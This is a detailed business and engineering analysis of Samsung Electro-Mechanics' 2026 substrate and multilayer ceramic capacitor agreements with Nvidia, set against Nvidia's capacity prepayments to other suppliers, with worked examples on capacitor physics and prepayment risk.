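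The two companies give different reasons for the choice. Samsung Electro-Mechanics attributes it to proven manufacturing skill. Kim lists very fine wiring, control of warpage, and the ability to put capacitors inside the substrate. These include ceramic capacitors and silicon ones, which are made with chip-making methods. The company makes both kinds, and its chief executive, Chang Duck-hyun, has presented the combination of substrates and capacitors as its main advantage.

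Nvidia put more weight on capacity. Debora Shoquist, its executive vice president of operations, told the press that the agreement "broadens our network of substrate partners", according to Lee. The reasons are compatible, but substrates are so scarce that a competent supplier with room to build may not need to be better than its rivals. Nvidia also gains some protection from having a third large supplier, in a third country. If an earthquake or a yield problem stopped a factory in Japan or Taiwan, the Korean lines could keep running, although they could not immediately take over products they had not yet qualified to make.

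### How full the factories are

Samsung Electro-Mechanics' substrate factories ran at 70 percent of capacity in 2025 and 89 percent in the first half of 2026. If capacity stayed roughly the same, average monthly output rose by a little over a quarter.

Unused capacity came to 41,000 square metres, or 11 percent. Not all of that is available, because few factories run at 100 percent for long. They stop machines for maintenance and lose time when they switch products.

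These figures also combine different products. Package substrates for memory chips are usually smaller and have fewer layers than those for large processors, and a line that makes one type can't simply switch to the other. The utilization rate of the FC-BGA lines alone is more relevant to Nvidia. 권 reports that securities analysts put this rate in the low 90 percent range for the second quarter. This outside estimate suggests that the lines Nvidia needs had even less spare capacity than the average.

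The product mix also affects how to interpret the "significant" share. Nvidia's orders are for high-end substrates, but the companies measure them against capacity for all types. If FC-BGA made up half of total capacity and Nvidia took 20 percent of the total, it would be taking 40 percent of FC-BGA capacity. Samsung Electro-Mechanics could therefore depend on Nvidia much more in its most advanced business than the overall figure suggests.

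### Whether the September plan includes the Nvidia lines

In September, Samsung Electro-Mechanics announced a 6.78 trillion won expansion, with 4.27 trillion won for Sejong and 2.51 trillion won for its subsidiary in Vietnam. The new line in Sejong is due to begin mass production in September 2028.

The September plan is about three and a half times the size of the company's previous expansion. TechPowerUp reported in 2024 that the company had invested 1.9 trillion won in FC-BGA production.

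Neither company has said whether the Nvidia lines are part of the 6.78 trillion won or in addition to it. 권 describes the two investments in the same article without explaining how they relate.

The two projects probably overlap in Sejong. Both add lines for the same type of substrate at the same site, and the company announced them about a month apart. It was almost certainly negotiating with Nvidia when it drew up the September plan. The dates also agree fairly well. A line that starts in September 2028 would reach high output in 2029, the year the company gave in November for the start of full-scale mass production for Nvidia.

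The September plan, as 권 reports it, includes Sejong and Vietnam but not Busan, so any new Nvidia line in Busan must belong to another budget. Vietnam does not appear in the Nvidia agreement. The plan and the agreement therefore most likely overlap in part, with some or all of the Nvidia lines in Sejong inside the plan and the Busan lines outside it.

Samsung Electro-Mechanics' risk depends heavily on whether the customers' money pays for part of the existing Sejong plan or for additional lines. If the unconfirmed figure of 3.7 trillion won is accurate and the money goes toward the existing plan, Nvidia and Tesla would cover about 87 percent of the 4.27 trillion won the company had already committed to spend, leaving it to find less than 600 billion won. If the money is for additional lines, the factory would be much bigger and total investment in Sejong would be almost 8 trillion won, but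 the company would still have to pay the original 4.27 trillion won itself.

### Supply before and after the new lines open

Nvidia expects substrates from Samsung Electro-Mechanics well before the new Sejong line is ready. According to 杨, the existing Korean lines provide capacity immediately, and the agreement also supports factory upgrades and new factories. These will add capacity at different times.

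For the rest of 2026 and most of 2027, Nvidia will probably depend on existing lines. Those are nearly full, so Samsung Electro-Mechanics has few ways to supply it with more. The company can use the last of its spare capacity, make a larger share of its substrates pass inspection, or give Nvidia space that would otherwise go to another customer. Some of the "immediate" capacity may be what the company was making for Nvidia before October.

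Upgrades take longer, but they usually don't need a new building. A factory can replace the machines that limit its output, or add inspection equipment that catches faults earlier. Nvidia describes the November amendment as partly about such upgrades. Because so many large substrates are lost to defects, even a modest rise in yield could produce a useful number of extra substrates from the same machines.

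New buildings add the most capacity but take the longest. The company has to construct clean rooms, install and adjust equipment, and make trial substrates for the customer to test. Even if the Sejong line starts on time in September 2028, it will operate for only four months of that year, and new lines often begin with low yields.

This makes the forecast for 2028 look demanding. For Nvidia to take a significant share of the company's capacity that year, most of its substrates will have to come from existing or upgraded lines, unless some dedicated lines open before the one in the September plan. The Busan lines might open earlier, since the company already makes advanced substrates there, but it has not given a date for them. The forecast could also refer to the capacity Nvidia will have reserved by the end of 2028, which would be easier to achieve than the same share of a full year's output.

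The agreement may therefore affect other customers before the new factories open, including AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor in AI processors. In 2024, Samsung Electro-Mechanics announced that it was supplying AMD with substrates for large data centres, and TechPowerUp reported that the company made them in Busan and Vietnam. If Nvidia now wants more substrates from Busan, it and AMD may need the same equipment.

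AMD and Nvidia have each invested in suppliers' capacity, and Wang sees them as now competing for control of manufacturing as well as on chip design and performance. Dedicated lines would reduce the conflict for Samsung Electro-Mechanics, because Nvidia's orders would no longer compete directly with AMD's for the same machines. Until those lines open, the company has to decide who gets its limited capacity. The Vietnamese expansion could help it reassure customers other than Nvidia.

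### The risk of depending on one customer

Analysts have mostly treated Nvidia's money as a sign of confidence in future demand. According to 권, the South Korean brokerage iM Securities thinks Nvidia's support shows that demand is visible through 2028 and that Nvidia takes the possibility of a substrate shortage seriously. The second point is stronger, because a buyer that could easily find substrates elsewhere would have little reason to pay for another company's factory.

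The new Sejong line is due to start in September 2028, close to the end of the period in which iM Securities considers demand visible. A substrate factory has to run for years to recover its cost, so much of the return will depend on orders in 2029 and after. Nvidia's support suggests that it expects to need the substrates then, but the companies haven't disclosed how long Nvidia has promised to buy them.

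Competition will also have increased by then. 张 expects the shortage of AI hardware to ease substantially during 2027 and 2028 as Nvidia's suppliers complete their expansions. Ibiden's new capacity is due to start ramping up in early 2028, and Unimicron's is due to reach full production in mid-2028. Samsung Electro-Mechanics could finish its largest lines just as substrates become easier to buy, although delays or continued growth in demand could keep substrates scarce.

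The company committed much of its earlier 1.9 trillion won in 2021 and 2022, when substrates were also scarce. Demand for personal computers and ordinary servers then weakened, and in 2025 the company was using only 70 percent of its capacity.

Forecasts have also been unreliable. In 2024, the market research firm Prismark expected the substrate market to grow by about 7 percent a year, from 15.2 trillion won in 2024 to 20 trillion won in 2028, according to TechPowerUp. The September plan alone would cost a third of the sales predicted for 2028. Demand for AI chips has probably made that forecast much too low, which suggests that the industry could also overestimate growth.

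Samsung Electro-Mechanics is responding by selling more of its production in advance through long-term contracts. Tsai (2026), in *Samsung Electro-Mechanics extends long-term contracts to memory substrates, totaling KRW4.3T*, put their total value at 4.3 trillion won on the morning of 21 October, before the Nvidia announcement. The contracts covered ceramic capacitors, silicon capacitors and, as a recent addition, memory substrates. The total equaled about 42 percent of the company's 2024 sales, but the company will earn it over several years.

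Such contracts are most useful to a company that has to build before it can sell. A firm order lets it buy equipment with less fear that prices will fall before the line opens. If the customer also pays part of the cost, the supplier needs to borrow less, and the customer has a reason to keep using the factory. Samsung Electro-Mechanics gets both a firm order and customer funding for the Nvidia lines, provided the contract commits Nvidia to buy.

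The most important missing term is a commitment to buy a minimum quantity. A "take-or-pay" clause, for example, would make Nvidia pay for that quantity even if it didn't need the substrates. Without something similar, Nvidia could reduce its orders in a slump and leave the supplier to find other customers for its specialised production lines. Nvidia would be reluctant to do this because it would lose some of the benefit of its own investment, but its size would let it absorb the loss more easily than the supplier could.

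Dedicated lines also make it harder to replace a lost customer. The basic machines can make substrates for other companies, but each buyer has its own designs and must test the substrates before accepting them. That could take many months, during which the factory would earn little. The obvious alternatives, AMD and the large cloud companies that design their own chips, would probably be cutting orders at the same time as Nvidia in a slump caused by weaker spending on AI.

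## The November 2026 amendment and the supply of capacitors

Nvidia and Samsung Electro-Mechanics described their amended agreement on 17 and 18 November, and their accounts only partly match. Samsung Electro-Mechanics' account covered more, but the company published no terms for the capacitors or the further funding.

### What each company announced

Nvidia's main aim was what it called "improving production capabilities at existing factories", in a passage that also covers Kinsus, a Taiwanese substrate maker. For Samsung Electro-Mechanics, this seems to mean improving day-to-day operations. According to Nam, the company plans to run its lines in Sejong and Busan more efficiently, keep quality high and adjust output as demand changes.

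Samsung Electro-Mechanics said it would also keep expanding its supply of substrates for Nvidia's next-generation graphics processors. It also discussed additional financial support, and the coverage of this is easy to misread. Nam first lists the support as part of the expanded partnership, but later explains that Nvidia is only considering it. Evertiq's *Samsung Electro-Mechanics, Nvidia strengthen collaboration on AI infrastructure* (2026), which follows the press release closely, uses the word "reviewing". In the Busan daily Busan Ilbo, 배's *‘엔비디아’ 계약에 삼성전기 생산 확장* (2026) reports that the company could not yet give the amount of support, the size of any expansion or the number of new staff, because all of these depended on further talks.

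Only Samsung Electro-Mechanics has said that the collaboration now includes MLCCs. EconoTimes' *Samsung Electro-Mechanics Adds MLCCs to Nvidia's AI Partnership* (2026) compared the two announcements and found no mention of capacitors in Nvidia's. Samsung Electro-Mechanics gave no volumes, prices or delivery dates for them. Its release quotes Nvidia's Debora Shoquist, but she refers only to "our substrate supply partnership". Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, also mentioned only substrates when she told investors about the agreement.

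Nvidia probably doesn't dispute the capacitor plan, since a supplier would be unlikely to publish it beside a customer's statement without permission. But the plan may be at an earlier stage than the substrate amendment. It's also unclear what Nvidia would buy. Contract manufacturers mount most MLCCs on circuit boards, so Nvidia could be reserving parts for them or ordering capacitors that go inside the substrates.

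### Full-scale production from 2029

Samsung Electro-Mechanics now aims for "full-scale" mass production from 2029. In October, it had projected that Nvidia would take a significant share of its substrate capacity by 2028. EconoTimes points out that the company has not explained how the two dates fit together.

They are compatible if 2029 refers to when the new lines reach full output. *삼성전기, AI 서버용 MLCC·인덕터 2900억 공급계약⋯올해 누적 3.6조* (황, 2026) reports that the company will spend its 4.27 trillion won in Sejong by May 2028 and start the new line that September, which leaves little of 2028 for raising output.

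According to 황, when Samsung Electro-Mechanics announced the Sejong investment on 28 September, it was already counting on investment support and medium- to long-term orders from global customers. It named none of them, but Nvidia fits the description. This makes it more likely that the money from Nvidia's October agreement helps pay for the Sejong plan, and less likely that it pays for a second set of lines there.

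The company linked the 2029 target to the funding under review in November, which would pay for infrastructure and advanced manufacturing equipment. EconoTimes' *AI Demand Seen Lifting MLCC Contract Prices in Q1 2027* (2026) summarizes a report that lead times for FC-BGA machinery have reached 30 months. Substrate makers are paying in advance to reserve this equipment. Machines ordered in November 2026 may not arrive before mid-2029, so any that Nvidia's extra money buys will probably be too late for 2028. If Nvidia decides against the funding, the Sejong line could still open on time, but the company might reach full output later or at a smaller scale.

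### How a multilayer ceramic capacitor works

A capacitor stores charge on two conductors with an insulator between them. It holds more charge at a given voltage if the conductors have a larger area or are closer together. An MLCC fits a large area into a small space by stacking hundreds of very thin layers.

Manufacturers mix a ceramic powder, usually based on barium titanate, into a liquid and spread the mixture into thin sheets. They print a pattern of metal, typically nickel, on each sheet, stack the sheets, press them together and cut the stack into tiny blocks. A furnace then hardens the ceramic at more than 1,000 °C. Alternate metal layers reach opposite ends of the block, so a metal cap at each end connects half of them. The finished part behaves like hundreds of small capacitors connected in parallel.

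For a stack of *N* insulating layers, the capacitance is

C = N × ε × A / d

where *A* is the overlapping area of the metal, *d* is the thickness of each ceramic layer and *ε* is a measure of how well the ceramic supports an electric field. As an invented example, take 400 layers, each 1 µm thick, with half a square millimetre of overlap. If the ceramic is 3,000 times as effective as empty space, the part has a capacitance of about 5.3 microfarads (µF).

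Halving the thickness of the ceramic would double the capacitance of each layer and make room for more layers. But a thinner layer withstands less voltage, and a single grain of dirt or a small gap can ruin it. This is one reason few companies can make the best MLCCs.

Capacitance changes with temperature too, and industry codes specify how much it may vary. An X5R part stays within 15 percent of its nominal capacitance up to 85 °C, and an X6S part stays within 22 percent up to 105 °C. AI servers run hot, so they often need X6S parts. Designers also have to allow for the drop in capacitance when a steady voltage is applied.

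### When a processor's current jumps

A large AI processor might run at about 0.8 volts. At that voltage, a chip using 1,000 watts draws 1,250 amperes. TechNews' *AI 引爆 MLCC 超級週期提前引爆！外資喊加買國巨目標價至 1,515 元* (2026) cites a foreign brokerage that points to the very low operating voltage of AI accelerator boards to explain demand for MLCCs. At such low voltages, a dip of a few hundredths of a volt can make a calculation fail.

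The current can also jump by hundreds of amperes within nanoseconds (billionths of a second) when thousands of circuits on the chip start working at the same time. The voltage regulator, the circuit that feeds the chip, typically needs hundreds of nanoseconds or more to respond. Until it does, capacitors supply the extra current, and their voltage falls as they lose charge.

The capacitance needed to keep that fall within a limit is

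C = I × t / ΔV

where *I* is the extra current, *t* is the time for which the capacitors must supply it and *ΔV* is the permitted dip. Suppose a processor suddenly needs another 500 amperes, the capacitors must cover the first 10 nanoseconds, and the voltage may fall by 24 millivolts, or 3 percent of 0.8 volts:

C = 500 A × 0.00000001 s / 0.024 V ≈ 0.000208 F, or about 208 µF

About 40 of the 5.3 µF capacitors in the earlier example would hold enough charge. Covering a full microsecond would take a hundred times as much capacitance, or about 20,800 µF. Designers therefore split the capacitance among several places. The chip's own circuits provide a little for the first moments, capacitors in or on the package supply current next, and larger ones on the circuit board supply it until the regulator can meet the demand.

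### Why the capacitors have to be close

The 40 capacitors could store enough charge and still fail to deliver it in time. Any path that carries current has inductance, a resistance to rapid change that comes from the magnetic field around the current. A longer path usually has more of it. (The time a signal takes to travel is a smaller problem, since signals cross several centimetres of circuit board in less than a nanosecond.)

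The voltage lost to inductance is

V = L × ΔI / Δt

where *L* is the inductance and *ΔI* is the change in current over the time *Δt*. Suppose each capacitor and its connections have an inductance of 300 picohenries, a plausible figure for a small MLCC on a board. Forty in parallel share the current, which brings the total down to 7.5 picohenries. If the current rises by 500 amperes over 10 nanoseconds, the loss is 0.375 volts, almost half the processor's supply and more than 15 times the permitted dip.

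To keep this loss to 24 millivolts, the total inductance must be below about half a picohenry. That would take more than 600 capacitors at 300 picohenries each, but only 63 if shorter connections reduced each capacitor's inductance to 30 picohenries. A real processor is easier to supply than this because the capacitance on the chip softens the jump before it reaches the package. Even so, many small capacitors generally respond faster than a few large ones with the same total capacitance.

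Space next to a processor is limited, so manufacturers also put capacitors underneath it, inside the substrate. Current then has a short vertical route to the chip. But the capacitors take up room that wiring could use, and a faulty one inside a finished substrate may ruin the whole board.

Samsung Electro-Mechanics makes both substrates and capacitors, so it can adjust the size of the capacitor and the space for it together. An Nvidia order for embedded capacitors would also be harder to move to another supplier than an order for capacitors on a board, because Nvidia would have to retest the substrate and capacitors as a unit.

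### Silicon capacitors

Silicon capacitors can sit even closer to the chip. Manufacturers make them on silicon wafers, usually by etching deep, narrow holes and lining the holes with thin conducting and insulating films. The holes give a very thin part a large surface area. Samsung Electro-Mechanics (2026) says these capacitors go inside high-performance packages, such as those of AI graphics processors and high-bandwidth memory.

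The company claims that its silicon capacitors have more than 100 times lower "resistance (ESL/ESR)" than conventional MLCCs. This term combines two separate properties, the capacitor's own inductance (ESL) and its electrical resistance (ESR). A hundredfold reduction in inductance would be very useful when current jumps suddenly. But the company gives no test conditions, and the claim appears to compare the parts alone. Connections in the package add inductance, so the improvement at the processor would probably be smaller.

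MLCCs are generally cheaper for the charge they store, and a silicon capacitor small enough to fit beside a die often stores less charge. A package can use silicon capacitors for the fastest changes in current and MLCCs for slower and larger ones, so Samsung Electro-Mechanics' silicon capacitor sales are unlikely to replace much of its MLCC sales.

Samsung Electro-Mechanics received its first large order for silicon capacitors in May 2026, worth about 1.5 trillion won for deliveries in 2027 and 2028. It did not name the buyer. Nvidia and the other companies that design large AI processors are all obvious candidates. When Samsung Electro-Mechanics widened its collaboration with Nvidia in November, it mentioned only MLCCs, not silicon capacitors.

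### A year of long-term contracts

By November, Samsung Electro-Mechanics had several large capacitor contracts with customers it did not name. On 6 October, two weeks before the original Nvidia announcement, the company disclosed a 282 billion won ($210 million) contract to supply MLCCs throughout 2027 (Lee, 2026, *Samsung Electro-Mechanics lands $210 mil. MLCC supply deal*). The filing did not name the buyer because of a confidentiality agreement. The contract was one of the smaller ones, equal to 2.5 percent of the company's 2025 sales.

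| Announced in 2026 | Product | Value (billion won) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 May | Silicon capacitors | about 1,500 |
| 30 June | MLCCs for AI servers | 454 |
| July | MLCCs for AI servers | 295 |
| 1 September | MLCCs for AI servers | 1,072 |
| 29 September | MLCCs and inductors for AI servers | about 290 |
| 6 October | MLCCs | 282 |
| 19 October | Memory substrates | 360 |
| 30 October | MLCCs for AI servers | 879 |

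*Samsung Electro-Mechanics' long-term deals top KRW5 trillion* (Wang, 2026) gives a total of about 5.18 trillion won, slightly more than the sum of these figures. Nearly two thirds of it comes from MLCC contracts, including the one that also covers inductors (coils that help smooth the current). The Nvidia substrate agreement has no published value and does not appear to be in the total.

Most of the buyers are anonymous. Nam (2026), in *Samsung Electro-Mechanics bags $294 mil. MLCC supply deal with US Big Tech*, describes the June customer as a large American technology company. By September, Samsung Electro-Mechanics had long-term MLCC agreements with more than ten customers. Some have begun to commit money towards new capacity, so Nvidia is not the only customer helping to pay for the company's growth.

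### The 40 percent market share

Samsung Electro-Mechanics says that an AI server uses more than ten times as many multilayer ceramic capacitors (MLCCs) as a conventional server, and that the company has more than 40 percent of the market for AI-server MLCCs. Both figures also appear in Korean newspapers but seem to come from the company.

The tenfold figure is plausible. An AI server can contain eight or more large processors, each with many capacitors around it, while an ordinary server often has two smaller processors. The ratio depends heavily on which servers the company is comparing, and it does not specify them. Outside analysts support the general point but do not confirm the number. Kazunori Ito of the research firm Morningstar told the South China Morning Post that higher power consumption and more complex chips were driving demand for small, high-capacitance, heat-resistant MLCCs.

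A Goldman Sachs estimate cited in Samsung Electro-Mechanics (2026) allows a rough check of the market share. The estimate is that the AI-server MLCC market was worth $1.4 billion in 2025 and will grow by about 34 percent a year, to $5.8 billion in 2030, which implies about $2.5 billion in 2027. The June and 1 September contracts, both for AI-server MLCCs to be delivered in 2027, are together worth about $1.1 billion. They would give the company about 44 percent of the forecast market, before counting sales to its other customers.

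So a share of 40 percent looks believable, and the forecast looks too low. Prices have risen since 2025, which increases the market's value even if the number of capacitors stays the same. A larger market would also make the two contracts a smaller share of it, so this check can't distinguish a share of 35 percent from one of 50 percent.

Samsung Electro-Mechanics' main rival is Murata Manufacturing of Japan, the world's largest MLCC maker across all uses. If Samsung Electro-Mechanics has 40 percent of the AI-server MLCC market, Murata could still have an equal or larger share. Murata plans to invest about 1 trillion yen ($6.3 billion) in MLCC capacity by 2030, according to *Murata to invest JPY1 trillion in expanding MLCC capacity across Asia plants* (Hess, 2026). That is more than Goldman Sachs expects the whole AI-server MLCC market to be worth that year, although Murata's factories also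 make capacitors for phones, cars and other products.

### Prices and shortages

The shortage is mainly in high-end parts. In June, TrendForce's *CSP In-House ASIC Boom Drives MLCC Specification Concentration* (2026) reported that contract prices, apparently for the scarcest types, had more than doubled in the first half of the year. Cloud companies' own AI chips were adding to demand for the few kinds of capacitor that other AI hardware also needs. That month, shipments from Murata, Samsung Electro-Mechanics and Taiyo Yuden, another Japanese maker, each reached their highest monthly level in about five years, according to TechNews' *AI 需求催出日韓 MLCC 廠單月出貨新高，消費級訂單外溢效應續熱* (2026). DIGITIMES's *AI server demand drives sharp price gains in high-end MLCCs* (2026) reported that distributors in China were also charging much higher prices.

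Samsung Electro-Mechanics then raised its fourth-quarter prices more for ordinary capacitors than for scarce ones. Evertiq's *SEMCO raises MLCC prices* (2026) gives average increases of 25 to 30 percent for consumer X5R parts and expected increases of 10 to 20 percent for the X6S parts in AI servers. Samsung Electro-Mechanics wanted to discourage consumer orders and free production lines for high-end parts. Murata, Taiyo Yuden and Kyocera held their prices steady in August, but Japanese companies had begun to raise theirs by the end of November.

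Evertiq's *AI demand squeezes consumer MLCCs* (2026) reports that Japanese and Korean suppliers were reducing supply to consumer electronics makers in September, while Dell, HP, ASUS and Acer were testing Chinese alternatives. Consumer orders at the Japanese and Korean suppliers also fell by 20 to 25 percent in the fourth quarter. Spot prices for some basic types fell by about 5 percent before settling, whereas a general shortage would have raised them.

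IT之家's *TrendForce预测：AI CPU需求强劲，高容量MLCC缺货将延续至2027H1* (2026) reports TrendForce's forecast that high-capacitance MLCCs will remain in short supply into the first half of 2027. A month later, the shortage had spread from graphics-processor boards to parts for networking equipment and for the power circuits of ordinary processors. 东方财富网's *AI带动MLCC市场淡季不淡？* (2026) also cites TrendForce, for a forecast that AI-related orders will rise by about another 5 percent in the first quarter. Much of the evidence on shortages therefore comes from one research firm, although the manufacturers' price increases and their customers' willingness to sign long contracts also suggest that supply is short.

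Japanese and Korean makers have no new MLCC capacity scheduled for 2027, and most of their expansions will open in 2028 or later. If Nvidia wants more capacitors from Samsung Electro-Mechanics before then, most will have to come from lines that now make consumer parts or from capacity that other AI customers would otherwise use. Samsung Electro-Mechanics has already promised those customers much of its 2027 output.

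## Nvidia's payments to other suppliers

In 2026, Nvidia agreed to help pay for new capacity at no fewer than six suppliers, including Samsung Electro-Mechanics. Ibiden and Unimicron make substrates, Amkor and SPIL do advanced packaging, and KYEC tests chips. Nvidia also signed a substrate agreement with Kinsus of Taiwan, but did not state a payment. 张's account of the October announcement and Nvidia's November release give these terms for four of the companies:

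| Supplier | Place | Nvidia's payment | Capacity target | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ibiden | Ono, Japan | Prepayment of several billion dollars | Three times the plant's current capacity | Output rises from the first quarter of 2028 |
| Unimicron | Hsinchu, Taiwan | Prepayment, amount not stated | Not stated | Starts in the second quarter of 2027, full by mid-2028 |
| Kinsus | Taoyuan, Taiwan | None stated | Expansion of more than 3.5-fold in capacity for Nvidia | Starts in the second half of 2027, target date third quarter of 2028 |
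| Amkor | South Korea and Arizona | Nearly $3 billion in all, including prepayments | In South Korea, more than 300 percent more interposer capacity | End of 2028 for South Korea |

The targets start from different baselines, so the largest multiple isn't necessarily the largest expansion. Ibiden's figure is for a single plant, and Kinsus' is only for the capacity it dedicates to Nvidia. If that capacity is small today, multiplying it may not require a very big factory.

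Nvidia's contribution to Samsung Electro-Mechanics is probably a prepayment too. Wang reports that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, announced capacity prepayments for all three substrate makers at the October conference in Berlin.

### Substrate plants in Japan and Taiwan

Ibiden is probably the most important of these suppliers. It is believed to have more than half of the world market for the high-performance substrates in AI servers, according to *Nvidia Supplier Ibiden Bets $12.5 Billion on AI Chip Substrates* (Faisal, 2026). Its plant in Ono, Gifu prefecture, opened in October 2025, and Nvidia's prepayment supports the plan to triple the plant's capacity.

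On 30 November, Ibiden announced a much larger project, with four more factory buildings on a new site in Ono. The site covers about 165,000 square metres, roughly as much as the existing plant. The whole project would reportedly cost around 2 trillion yen ($12.5 billion). The board has approved a first step of 171.5 billion yen (about $1.1 billion), less than a tenth of the total. Nvidia's prepayment for Ono is therefore probably larger than the amount Ibiden has formally committed to the new project.

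Unimicron should have new capacity sooner. Wang reports that the company is expanding its Guangfu plant in Hsinchu to make more "KF substrates". KF is probably short for Kuang Fu, another spelling of the plant's name, rather than a special type of substrate. In September, Unimicron also bought a factory in Hukou from the tyre maker Bridgestone for more than NT$10 billion ($308 million), reportedly with strong backing from Nvidia. Using an existing site can save some construction time, which would help a customer that is short of substrates now.

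In late October, Wang reported that Nvidia was also discussing capacity with four other substrate makers: Kinsus, AT&S, Nan Ya PCB and LIST, a subsidiary of Zhen Ding. Kinsus signed three weeks later, which makes the report about the other three more credible. The talks covered support for particular plants or equipment, so Nvidia may be paying Kinsus, though it announced no amount.

Only the two Taiwanese companies have given 2027 dates for new capacity, so most of the growth from new lines over the next year or so will have to come from Taiwan.

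### Packaging, testing and optics

Amkor has two agreements with Nvidia. The July agreement supports packaging and testing in Arizona, and the companies will coordinate their long-term technology plans, according to 3D InCites (2026). The October agreement adds $1.3 billion for South Korea, and Frontier's *NVIDIA’s Capacity Push Changes the CIO AI Infrastructure Model* (2026) gives a total of $3 billion for both. Stanciuc put the July agreement at $1.5 billion, which would make the total $2.8 billion. That fits Nvidia's wording, "nearly $3 billion", a little better than $3 billion does.

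Nvidia will advance KYEC $1.1 billion for test facilities and equipment in the United States, where KYEC aims to begin high-volume production in April 2027. Nvidia is also adding test capacity in Taiwan and Singapore, and expects its total test capacity to double between 2026 and 2027.

SPIL has two projects in Taiwan. Nvidia is putting several billion dollars into the first, an expansion of advanced packaging due by mid-2029. The second is for optical engines, small units that turn electrical signals into light so that chips can send data over optical fibre. The companies want to increase optical engine capacity fifteenfold by mid-2027, and may then double it by the end of 2028.

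Most of the new test capacity is due first, followed by the substrate plants between 2027 and late 2028, and the packaging projects in Korea and Taiwan between the end of 2028 and mid-2029. If every supplier met its target, packaging could be a tighter limit than substrates for part of 2028. Frontier stresses that these are plans and reservations, and that much of the capacity does not exist yet.

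### Whether capacity rises to 2.5 times or by 2.5 times

Nvidia's three-year target for substrate capacity covers Ibiden, Samsung Electro-Mechanics and Unimicron together, and reports differ on its size. Capacity would grow by about 36 percent a year if the target is 2.5 times the current level, or by about 52 percent a year if the target is an increase of 2.5 times the current level, to 3.5 times.

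Wang writes that Nvidia aims to raise substrate capacity "to" 2.5 times its current level, and EconoTimes' *Nvidia Targets 2.5 Times Current Substrate Capacity Over Three Years* (2026) explicitly gives this figure as the total. Frontier writes "by" 2.5 times, and 张 uses both. In its November release, Nvidia called the target "an aggregate 2.5x increase", which could mean either.

The lower figure is much more likely. Ibiden plans to triple one plant and has others, so its total capacity will probably grow less than threefold over the period. For the group to reach 3.5 times its current capacity, the other two companies together would have to grow more than 3.5 times. Samsung Electro-Mechanics has forecast only double-digit annual growth in what it supplies to Nvidia. Writers also often say "by" when they mean "to".

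Nvidia's wording for Kinsus is also ambiguous, since "by more than 3.5x over current levels" could mean more than 3.5 or more than 4.5 times the present capacity. Nvidia set its 2.5-fold target before it announced the Kinsus agreement, so substrates from Kinsus should be in addition to that target.

### How a capacity-reservation prepayment works

A capacity-reservation prepayment is money a buyer pays in advance so that a supplier builds production capacity and holds it for that buyer. Nvidia's announcements leave out the detailed terms, but such contracts usually work like this:

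1. The buyer pays cash, either at once or in instalments as construction advances. The supplier now owes the buyer products, so the money is a liability in the supplier's accounts and an asset in the buyer's.
2. The supplier spends the money on buildings and machines. It normally owns them, and the buyer gets no shares in the company.
3. Once the new line has passed the buyer's tests, the supplier holds an agreed amount of its output for that buyer each month or quarter.
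4. The buyer orders parts and pays for them partly with the money it has already handed over. If the contract sets a credit of 20 percent, a $100 million invoice takes $80 million in new cash and $20 million from the prepayment.

If the buyer orders as much as it planned, it gets the whole prepayment back through smaller invoices, but it loses the use of the money until then. A billion dollars held by a supplier for two years could have earned about $100 million at 5 percent interest. The supplier avoids borrowing that billion from a bank.

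### What happens if demand falls by half

The risk depends mostly on the contract's terms for orders the buyer never places. In this invented example, a substrate supplier builds a factory for $1 billion, and a chip designer prepays $400 million of the cost. The designer plans to buy $500 million of substrates a year for four years, using up $100 million of the prepayment each year. Materials, labour and power cost the supplier 40 percent of the sale price.

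If all goes well, the supplier sells $2 billion of substrates, has $1.2 billion left after those running costs, and makes a profit of $200 million after paying for the factory.

If demand halves just as the factory opens, the designer buys only $1 billion of substrates over the four years. The supplier has $600 million after running costs, $400 million less than it spent on the factory, and half of the prepayment is still unused.

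| Outcome | Designer's payment for substrates it never gets | Supplier's profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| Demand as planned | $0 | $200 million profit |
| Demand halves, and the supplier refunds the unused prepayment | $0 | $400 million loss |
| Demand halves, and the supplier keeps the unused prepayment | $200 million | $200 million loss |
| Demand halves, and the designer must make up the supplier's lost margin | $600 million | $200 million profit |

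A refundable prepayment is effectively an interest-free loan. It helps the supplier build the factory but leaves the supplier with the whole loss if the orders disappear. To shift that risk to the buyer, the contract has to let the supplier keep any unused prepayment or include a take-or-pay clause.

The example exaggerates the supplier's loss in one respect, because a real factory would still be worth something after four years. It could also sell some of its output to other customers, unless they were cutting orders too.

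Prepayments could also change which suppliers lose orders first when demand falls. A buyer with unused credit at one factory has a good reason to keep ordering there and cut orders elsewhere, so in a mild slump Nvidia's prepaid suppliers might do fairly well at the expense of companies without such agreements.

### $390 billion in supply commitments

Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in its latest quarter, which ended on 25 October, according to secwatch.observer's summary of the company's filing, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). A year before that date, they were $50.3 billion, according to a copy of Nvidia's finance commentary from Boardroom Alpha. The commitments grew almost eightfold over the year, while quarterly revenue doubled.

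Nvidia has agreed to spend most of this money but has not yet paid it. In October 2025, it had about $3.5 billion in prepaid supply and capacity agreements. The 2026 deals with KYEC, Ibiden and Amkor should push that figure much higher, depending on how quickly Nvidia pays.

Only the payments to KYEC and Amkor have published amounts, and they total about $4 billion, or 1 percent of the $390 billion. Even if Ibiden and SPIL each received several billion dollars, capacity funding would be a small part of the total. The rest is presumably for wafers, memory, finished systems and the parts that suppliers will make on their new lines.

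Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reports quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion and a gross margin of 74.8 percent, which implies production costs of about $29 billion. At that rate, the $390 billion in commitments would cover more than three years of production. Nvidia would use it up sooner if it keeps growing, so the commitments make sense only if the company expects much more growth.

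### Why Nvidia pays in advance

The main argument for prepaying is that a missing part can cost much more than an unused one. Suppose a processor sells for $40,000 and costs $10,000 to make, including $200 for the substrate. Nvidia would lose $200 if a substrate went unused, but could lose $30,000 in profit if it were one short. With these invented figures, it's worth reserving another substrate if the chance of needing it is at least 1 in 150.

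This reasoning is weaker for a complete set of parts. If Nvidia reserves everything for one more processor and doesn't need it, it wastes $10,000, so the reservation is worthwhile only if the chance of selling that processor is above 1 in 4. Nvidia can sensibly reserve more substrates than it expects to use, but that doesn't justify reserving extra of every part, and the $390 billion covers far more than substrates.

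Nvidia can also easily afford these amounts. Its data-centre business brought in $107.6 billion in the quarter, or about $1.2 billion a day, so the advance to KYEC is less than one day of those sales. The supplier might not build a factory without an advance of that size.

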